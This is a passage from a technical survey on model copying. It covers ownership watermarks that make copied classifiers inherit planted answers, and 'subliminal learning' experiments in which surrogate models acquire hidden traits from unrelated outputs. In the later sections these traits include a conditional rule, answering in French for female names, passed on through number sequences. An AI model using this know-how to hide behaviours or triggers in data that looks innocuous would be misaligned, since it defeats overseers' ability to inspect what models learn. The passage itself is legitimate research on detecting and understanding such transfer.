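Whether these results show transfer without data overlap depends on which queries the copier sent. None of the outside queries came from the classes used to build the artificial class, but each query pool also contained 5% of the source model's training data. For the encyclopedia task, that is 28,000 entries, enough to fill more than half of the copier's 50,000 queries.

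The outside queries were also fairly close to the triggers in kind. In the CIFAR-20 test, both came from ImageNet. By ImageNet's usual numbering, the triggers showed digital clocks, digital watches, dining tables and dishcloths, while the outside queries showed only animals. However, CIFAR-20's household groups include clocks and tables, and a random 5% of the training images would contain about 25 of each. The source model would normally give those images their household labels, so the copy needn't have learned the planted label from them, but they would have activated similar features.

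The method also requires the artificial class to be close to the ordinary data, and Xiao and colleagues allow an ownership claim only if a similarity score between the two exceeds 0.98 out of 1. A copy can therefore learn the label of a class that the copier never queried, at least when the queries include some task data and varied material of a similar kind. The experiments don't test a copier whose queries resemble neither the task nor the triggers.

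### Wrong answers to the copier's own queries

An owner can choose triggers from the copier's own queries, so the method doesn't rely on triggers the copier never saw. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) leaves the source model unchanged and adds a system that occasionally gives a wrong answer.

1. The system combines each query with a secret key and computes a cryptographic hash, a 256-bit number that looks random but is always the same for the same query and key.
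2. If the first half of the number falls below a threshold, the query becomes a trigger. The threshold sets how often this happens.
3. The second half determines how the system shuffles the highest class probabilities to produce the wrong answer.
4. The owner records the query and its wrong answer under that client's name.

Repeating a query gives the same answer, even from a different account, so comparing the answers doesn't reveal the triggers. The design can also apply the hash to a simplified version of an image's features, so slightly altered copies usually get the same treatment.

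The owner needs few triggers. Szyller and colleagues wanted the probability of a false match to stay below $2^{-64}$ even after checking the records of a million clients. If a copy must match at least half of its triggers, 109 triggers are enough for a model with ten classes, and 27 for a model with 256. In their six settings, the owner had to answer between 0.027% and 0.43% of queries wrongly to plant that many.

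| Source model | Queries | Copy's trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mostly synthetic | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | Mostly synthetic | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Mostly synthetic | 71.2% |
| Traffic signs, large network | ImageNet photographs | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | ImageNet photographs | 100% |
| 256 kinds of object | ImageNet photographs | 93.5% |

These are high scores for foreign and synthetic queries, but they measure something different from the scores in the other experiments. The surrogate trained on every trigger together with its wrong answer, so it only had to memorise these pairs, which large networks do easily.

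A later test by Xu and colleagues suggests that the marks don't spread beyond the queries that carry them. They assumed that the copier had sent half of all the queries and other clients the rest. A copy that memorises all its own triggers and learns nothing about the others should then match on about 50% of all the triggers. In ordinary copying with soft labels, copies of the four source models they tested matched on 43 to 49%.

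### Answers that lean towards a planted label

*Neural Honeytrace* also changes the answers without retraining the source model, but its triggers are images that the copier never sends. The owner splices ordinary images together to make them and chooses a target class for them. The system then shifts each answer according to how similar the query is to the triggers.

If $h(x)$ is the source model's last feature layer and $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are the triggers, the similarity of a query $x$ is

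$$s(x) = \mathrm{clip}\Big(d - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h(x)-h(w_i)\|^2\Big),$$

where clipping keeps the value between 0 and 1, and $d$ sets how many queries the system affects. The system mixes the query's class scores $z$ with scores $z^*$ typical of the target class:

$$z' = (1-s^{a})\,z + s^{a}z^* .$$

It also replaces the whole answer with one for the target class with probability $s^{b}$. Both exponents are greater than 1, so the effect is weak for most queries and grows quickly near the triggers. If both are 2, a query with similarity 0.1 gets 1% of its scores from the target class and has a 1% chance of a replaced answer. At a similarity of 0.5, both figures are 25%.

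The copy can learn this trend from images only somewhat similar to the triggers and extend it to the triggers themselves. In the one-dimensional example, this corresponds to making the probability start to fall well before the exception. Xu and colleagues found a similar trend in a model marked with MEA-Defender, which suggests that successful trained-in triggers partly work this way too.

Hard labels hide small changes in probability. Xu and colleagues argue that a single correct label cannot carry an additional message, but that many labels together can if the system sometimes replaces them. Marking the answers this way makes some of them wrong, as it does in *DAWN*.

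They tested a CIFAR-10 source model with three photo collections and with synthetic queries from three generator methods, including Truong and colleagues' method. The synthetic row averages the available results for each kind of answer.

| Queries | Trigger accuracy, soft labels | Trigger accuracy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.0% | 47.8% |
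| Synthetic images | 57.7% | 66.2% |

The average for synthetic queries is 61.4% with a CIFAR-100 source model included. These scores count only triggers that unmarked models assign to a different class, so ordinary agreement shouldn't inflate them.

Trigger accuracy was lowest for the query set with the most overlap. The system's design partly explains this. To protect ordinary users, the system squares the similarity before using it when the source model gives its top class a probability of at least 95%. With both exponents at 2, a similarity of 0.5 shifts the scores by only about 6% instead of 25%. The source model is usually very confident about its own training images, so a copier who queries those receives a weaker mark. The table therefore shows how this system treats different query sets, and isn't evidence that less overlap generally helps copies inherit special behaviour.

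The altered answers can also make copies much worse at the ordinary task. With photograph queries and soft labels, copies of a CIFAR-100 model had 47.0% accuracy, compared with 65 to 67% under the other watermarks in the study. On 200 bird species, accuracy was 42.6%, compared with about 74%. The source models remained about as accurate as those with other watermarks.

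## Copies that start from the original's initial weights

In a small experiment on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues showed that a surrogate can learn to read handwritten digits without training on any digits or on the source model's class probabilities. The copier's queries are random noise, so they don't overlap with the training data, but the surrogate starts from the same initial weights as the source model did.

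### Learning digits from noise

The experiment uses a network with 13 outputs. Ten stand for the digits, and the other three have no meaning.

1. The researchers give the network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. They train the source model on MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. The three extra outputs have no targets, but they change anyway because the layers beneath them change.
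3. The copier sends images of random pixels and records only the three extra outputs.
4. The surrogate begins from the saved starting weights and trains to match those three outputs on the noise.
5. The researchers then test the surrogate's ten digit outputs on real digits.

The surrogate classified over half of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and found that accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%. Hinton and colleagues' surrogate had also recognised a digit missing from its queries, but it had learned from class probabilities on the other nine digits.

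Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran several controls in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using a smaller network with one hidden layer and 20 extra outputs. Their source model was 96.4% accurate.

| Surrogate | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, trained on noise | 75.2% |
| Same starting weights, no training | 8.4% |
| Different starting weights, trained on noise | 9.5% |
| Same starting weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.1% |
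| Same starting weights, only the extra outputs' layer trained | 8.4% |

The third row shows that not every network learns to recognise digits from the recorded outputs. The last row's result was certain in advance, because the weights trained in that case don't affect the digit outputs.

### Why a step on noise changes the answer on a digit

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network computes one internal feature, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The class score is twice this feature, and the extra output is three times this feature. Both models start with $w_1 = w_2 = 0$.

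Training the source model on a digit with pixels (1, 0) raises $w_1$ to 0.1, which gives the digit a class score of 0.2. The source model's extra output on the noise image (1, 1) is now 0.3, while the surrogate's is still 0. A gradient step to reduce this difference, with a learning rate of 0.05, raises each of the surrogate's weights by $0.05 \times 0.3 \times 3 = 0.045$. The surrogate's class score for the digit rises to 0.09, although it was never trained on that digit.

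The result depends on what the two models share. If the surrogate's extra output had been minus three times the feature, the same step would have lowered both weights, and the digit's score would have fallen to −0.09.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for one small step. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the source model's weights since the shared start, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the recorded outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' recorded outputs then differ by about $J\Delta\theta$. In the short derivation by Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, the surrogate's first step is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta\theta$. With learning rate $\eta$, its inner product with the source model's change is

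$$\Delta\theta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\,\Delta\theta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\theta\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

The surrogate's first step therefore never points away from the source model, whatever the queries are. The product is zero only if the source model's training did not change the recorded outputs to first order. If the source model took only one gradient step on its task, moving toward the source model also lowers the surrogate's loss on that task, or at least doesn't raise it.

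The source model's answers alone guarantee nothing about how a copy behaves on inputs far from the queries. The theorem's guarantee depends on the additional assumption that both models start from the same initial weights.

### From the weights to the class scores

The theorem is about weights, whereas Li, Ying and colleagues trace the effect to the class scores. Let $h(x)$ be the features in the last hidden layer, $z(x) = Wh(x)$ the class scores and $a(x) = Ah(x)$ the extra outputs. Let $J_h(x)$ describe how the features of $x$ respond to changes in the hidden weights. For a digit $x$ and a noise image $u$, the *kernel*

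$$K(x,u) = J_h(x)\,J_h(u)^\top$$

measures how strongly a weight change that alters the features of $u$ also alters those of $x$. Suppose the source model takes one gradient step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta_T$, and the surrogate then takes one step on $u$ with learning rate $\eta$. The surrogate's class scores for the digit change by

$$\Delta z(x) \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \nabla_z \ell(x), \qquad M = W\,K(x,u)\,A^\top,$$

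where $\ell(x)$ is the source model's loss on the digit.

Training the source model on the digit changes its extra outputs on the noise through $M^\top$. Training the surrogate to match those outputs then changes its class scores on the digit through $M$. For any vector $v$, $v^\top MM^\top v = \|M^\top v\|^2$, which can't be negative. This gives the alignment result that, to first order, the change in the surrogate's scores can't increase its loss on the digit. The change may still be too small to give the correct class the highest score. If the models start from different weights, the two matrices are no longer transposes of each other, and their product can move the scores in either direction.

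$M$ has one column for each extra output, so with three extra outputs, a step on one noise image can change the ten class scores in at most three independent directions. When Li, Ying and colleagues increased the number of extra outputs from one to ten, accuracy rose sharply, then levelled off at about 83%.

This limit applies to each noise image separately. Different images activate different hidden units, which changes the kernel, so the copy can learn more from many images than from one. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, got about 83% accuracy with a single extra output and a very large supply of noise images. With only 1,000 noise images in each pass of training, accuracy stopped at about 29% however many extra outputs they added.

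### Why noise works better than pictures

The two-pixel network also shows why varied inputs help. If the copier only sends (1, 1), the surrogate matches the extra output once both weights reach 0.05. The surrogate then scores the digit 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the image (0, 1) 0.1 instead of 0. Adding a second query, (1, −1), determines both weights.

Random noise varies every pixel independently, so it tests many combinations of weights. Handwritten digits vary much less, because their corners are nearly always blank and neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Li, Ying and colleagues found that uniform and Gaussian noise worked better than real MNIST digits. Shuffled-pixel digits and a single constant image did even worse or failed.

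They explain this partly by saying that the kernel between structured images and the task's images is close to zero. That is hard to believe when both are MNIST digits, which share many pixels. Their other explanation, that real digits activate a narrower range of features, is more convincing. It also fits the finding that varied photographs worked better than handwritten digits for copying ordinary image classifiers.

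The best kind of noise depends on the network. For a convolutional surrogate, Brockers and colleagues used noise that varied smoothly across the image, because independent random pixels didn't reliably activate the surrogate's features.

### Where the approximations stop

These formulas describe one small step near the shared start. In Kitkana and Arora's replication, the surrogate took about 300 steps, and the source model had already taken about 250. Li, Ying and colleagues extend their analysis to many steps by splitting each change in the class scores into three parts. One part keeps the helpful form $MM^\top$. Another comes from the network's features responding differently as training proceeds, and the last comes from the source model's training on other digits. Either of the last two can outweigh the helpful part on any single step. The researchers argue that these two parts average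 out over time, but they assume, without proof, that both behave like random noise with an average of zero.

Kitkana and Arora compared each of the surrogate's updates with the update that would most improve its digit classification. The two pointed in somewhat similar directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. This is larger than expected by chance, since two random directions in a network with 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative.

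Removing the helpful component from every update that had one reduced the surrogate's accuracy on digits to 10.1%, although it still matched the extra outputs just as well. The weak alignment therefore caused nearly all of the learning.

The effect also weakens if the source model's weights move too far from their initial values. When Zhang and Chen raised the source model's learning rate, the surrogate's accuracy first rose, because there was more for it to copy, then fell as the linear approximation broke down. Brockers and colleagues also found that surrogates of very wide networks failed, even though they shared every starting weight and the source models were still accurate. The main cause was random drift in the weights of the surrogate's extra outputs during training.

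### Which starting weights have to match

In the control with different starting weights, Li, Ying and colleagues changed all the weights at once, while Brockers and colleagues changed them layer by layer, which shows more precisely which starting weights matter. When one or both hidden layers started from new random weights, the surrogate learned less, but with enough extra outputs it still learned to classify digits. New weights for the extra outputs mostly prevented it from learning to classify digits, and new weights for the digit outputs kept accuracy at chance.

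The extra outputs are many random combinations of the source model's features. The surrogate can rebuild the features from them, but only if both models compute these outputs from their features in the same way. The digit output layer turns the features into labels. Training on noise never adjusts this layer, so the surrogate must start with a suitable one. Otherwise, it may compute the right features for a 3 but still produce the wrong label.

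In this experiment, the surrogate and the source model had to share output layers, but not their whole initialisation. When the output layers matched, the surrogate could have one hidden layer more or fewer than the source model, or even be a convolutional network. Its capacity still had to be similar, because surrogates that were too narrow couldn't match the extra outputs, and very wide ones fitted the noise without learning features that worked on digits.

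### Swapped labels behind ordinary outputs

Few real classifiers have meaningless extra outputs, so Zhang and Chen tested whether a surrogate can pick up a planted behaviour from a model's ordinary answers on another task. They trained a clean network to classify both MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes, with ten outputs for each. They then made the source model by training this network further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The surrogate started from the clean network and trained only on the source model's digit scores for MNIST images.

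They measured how often each model confused trousers and sandals in the planted way. The clean network never did.

- With small convolutional networks, the surrogate inherited almost none of the swap.
- With a fully connected network of only four hidden units, its rate was 41% of the source model's, with a standard error of 16 points.
- With wider fully connected networks, it inherited less.

Zhang and Chen also estimated that about 11% of the relevant weight change was visible in the digit scores for the narrow network, and close to none for the convolutional ones. A network with more capacity can apparently handle digits and clothes with largely separate weights, so its digit scores reveal little about the clothes. Their main subject, a simulated quantum network, mixes the two tasks much more, and its surrogate reached 95% of the source model's rate.

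Starting a copy from the original's initial weights doesn't ensure that it learns a planted behaviour. The copier must also use queries whose outputs depend on the weights responsible for that behaviour.

### A language model that answers some names in French

A language model's ordinary outputs are already broad, since the same final layer scores every word and number. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether number sequences could pass on a behaviour that appears only under a particular condition.

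The researchers trained a source model, based on the public model Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. The training data had 226 such prompts, plus 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name, all answered in English. The source model then continued 200,000 short lists of numbers. The researchers discarded continuations that the original Qwen model would also have produced, and kept the half of the rest that was most characteristic of the source model. This left about 90,000, none of which contained names or French.

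The surrogate started from the original Qwen model and learned the source model's probabilities for each next token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. The probabilities covered only the 29 tokens that can occur in a number sequence, so they couldn't directly show a preference for French words. The figures are averages over three source models, each with its own surrogate.

| Prompt | Source model answers in French | Surrogate answers in French |
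|---|---|---|
| Female names from the source model's training | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| New female names | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| Male names, or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The male names are a control, because a surrogate that simply preferred French would have used it for them too. These surrogates instead learned part of the condition and applied it to names the source model had never trained on. They also answered in French on 17.3% of prompts with female names in a new sentence pattern.

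The size of the effect is uncertain, since the three surrogates answered in French on 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with familiar female names. It also depended heavily on the training method. In the main experiment, both models were trained using LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices, in their attention layers only. When both models also had matrices of the same rank in their other layers, French answers never exceeded 1%.

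The surrogate can also learn the rule from the numbers alone, without the probabilities, but this takes far more data. In one run with 4.5 million sequences, the surrogate reached 17.0% French on familiar female names before falling to 8.5%, and it stayed at 0.0% on male names. The source model in that run got its rule differently, from a fixed vector added to its internal activations.

### Is shared initialisation necessary in language models?

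Early results suggested that a copy must start from the original's initial weights. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences didn't pass between different base models. Dubiński and colleagues also saw no transfer in a letter-counting test. They trained Nemotron, a model from another family, on a letter-counting Qwen model's answers to unrelated instructions. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on ordinary Qwen answers. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

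Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, propose one explanation for such failures. They argue that the transfer happens through accidental connections in the weights, such as a link between owls and particular numbers, and that a model with different weights would have different connections. As evidence, they report that much more of the preference passed to the surrogate when they added the same random noise to both models' weights.

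*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activations. Telling a source model to love cats shifts its activations in one direction, and the surrogate learns a similar shift because doing so helps it predict the source model's numbers. In another model, the direction for cats may affect numbers differently. When the researchers applied such directions in the model OLMo, it became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

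The strongest evidence against a strict requirement that surrogates share the source model's initial weights comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). The study used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. Within a family, some models began pretraining (the long initial training on general text) from the same random weights but differed in the order or content of that text. Others began from different random weights. The source models learned to favour an animal and then produced number sequences for the surrogates to learn from.

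The table shows how often a surrogate gave the animal a higher probability than every control surrogate did. The last column is the median increase over the matching control, in percentage points, for those runs only.

| Source model and surrogate | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
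| Pythia, different random weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different random weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

With Pythia models that differed in both respects, 5,010 runs beat every control. This is too many to be explained by chance, which would produce more than 586 such runs only one time in twenty. The effect therefore doesn't require shared initialisation, but it is far stronger and more reliable when the same pretrained model is used.

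"Shared initialisation" also has two meanings here. In Cloud and colleagues' theorem, it means the weights from which both models begin the training in question, which for language models are those of the pretrained base model. Only the "same model" rows meet that condition. The other meaning is sharing just the random weights from before pretraining, which helped in Pythia but gave no clear advantage in OLMo.

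Tang and colleagues' results may differ from earlier ones partly because their test was more sensitive. They measured the probability of one word over thousands of runs with many training settings, so they could detect an increase of one or two points. A test of letter-counting accuracy with a single pair of models could easily miss an effect that small. Many of Tang and colleagues' strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that made the surrogates worse at ordinary language, although weaker effects appeared earlier in training.

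The language models also have more in common with each other than the MNIST networks do. Two randomly initialised digit classifiers start with no common features, and nothing gives their extra outputs a common meaning. Language models trained on similar text have already learned related features, and the Pythia and OLMo models in these tests have similar vocabularies. Pretraining may therefore provide some of the compatibility that Brockers and colleagues had to create by copying the output layers. They expect their account to extend to language models but haven't tested this.

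Tang and colleagues also trained surrogates on the source model's probabilities for ordinary text. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is weaker evidence of a hidden channel, because those probabilities include the scores for animal names. In another version, the researchers used only the ten most likely tokens at each position and left animal names out of the training loss. Almost none of the preference then passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, but some still passed when both models were the same.

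The forum post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* gives weak support to the view that a copy doesn't strictly need to start from the original's initial weights. It tested five Pythia models with different random seeds and found no clear advantage when the source model and surrogate had the same seed. Two of the five models were better at both passing on and picking up the trait, a tendency to write about entertainment. However, the surrogates learned from choices between ordinary written answers, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

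### Why the image surrogates could start from random weights

Kim and colleagues' surrogates started from their own random weights, yet one trained on house numbers gave 72 of the 100 planted labels. The copier received probabilities for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Training on these adjusted the surrogate's class outputs directly, so it could learn which output meant "truck". In the noise experiment, nothing trains the digit outputs, so their meaning has to come from the starting weights.

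House numbers are also varied enough for a new network to develop useful features, while random pixels are much less useful for this. In *MAZE*, surrogates that started from random weights and queried the target with random pixels did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and poorly on Fashion-MNIST, even when they received full class probabilities. The digit surrogate with shared starting weights reached 75% accuracy from outputs unrelated to digits. The comparison is rough because digits are an easier task, but the advantage is large.

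Starting a copy from the original's initial weights matters much less when the queries are informative. When Jagielski and colleagues queried a model with its own training images, sharing those weights barely raised the copy's agreement with the original.

Someone who can only see a classifier's answers usually can't get its initial weights, but someone who builds on the same public language model as the source model already has the shared starting point. Even with that starting point, a small set of arbitrary triggers may not transfer to the copy. The French rule covered a whole category of names, and the digit surrogate learned the source model's main task. The swapped clothing labels are closer to a planted trigger set, and the convolutional surrogates reproduced almost none of that behaviour despite starting from the same weights.
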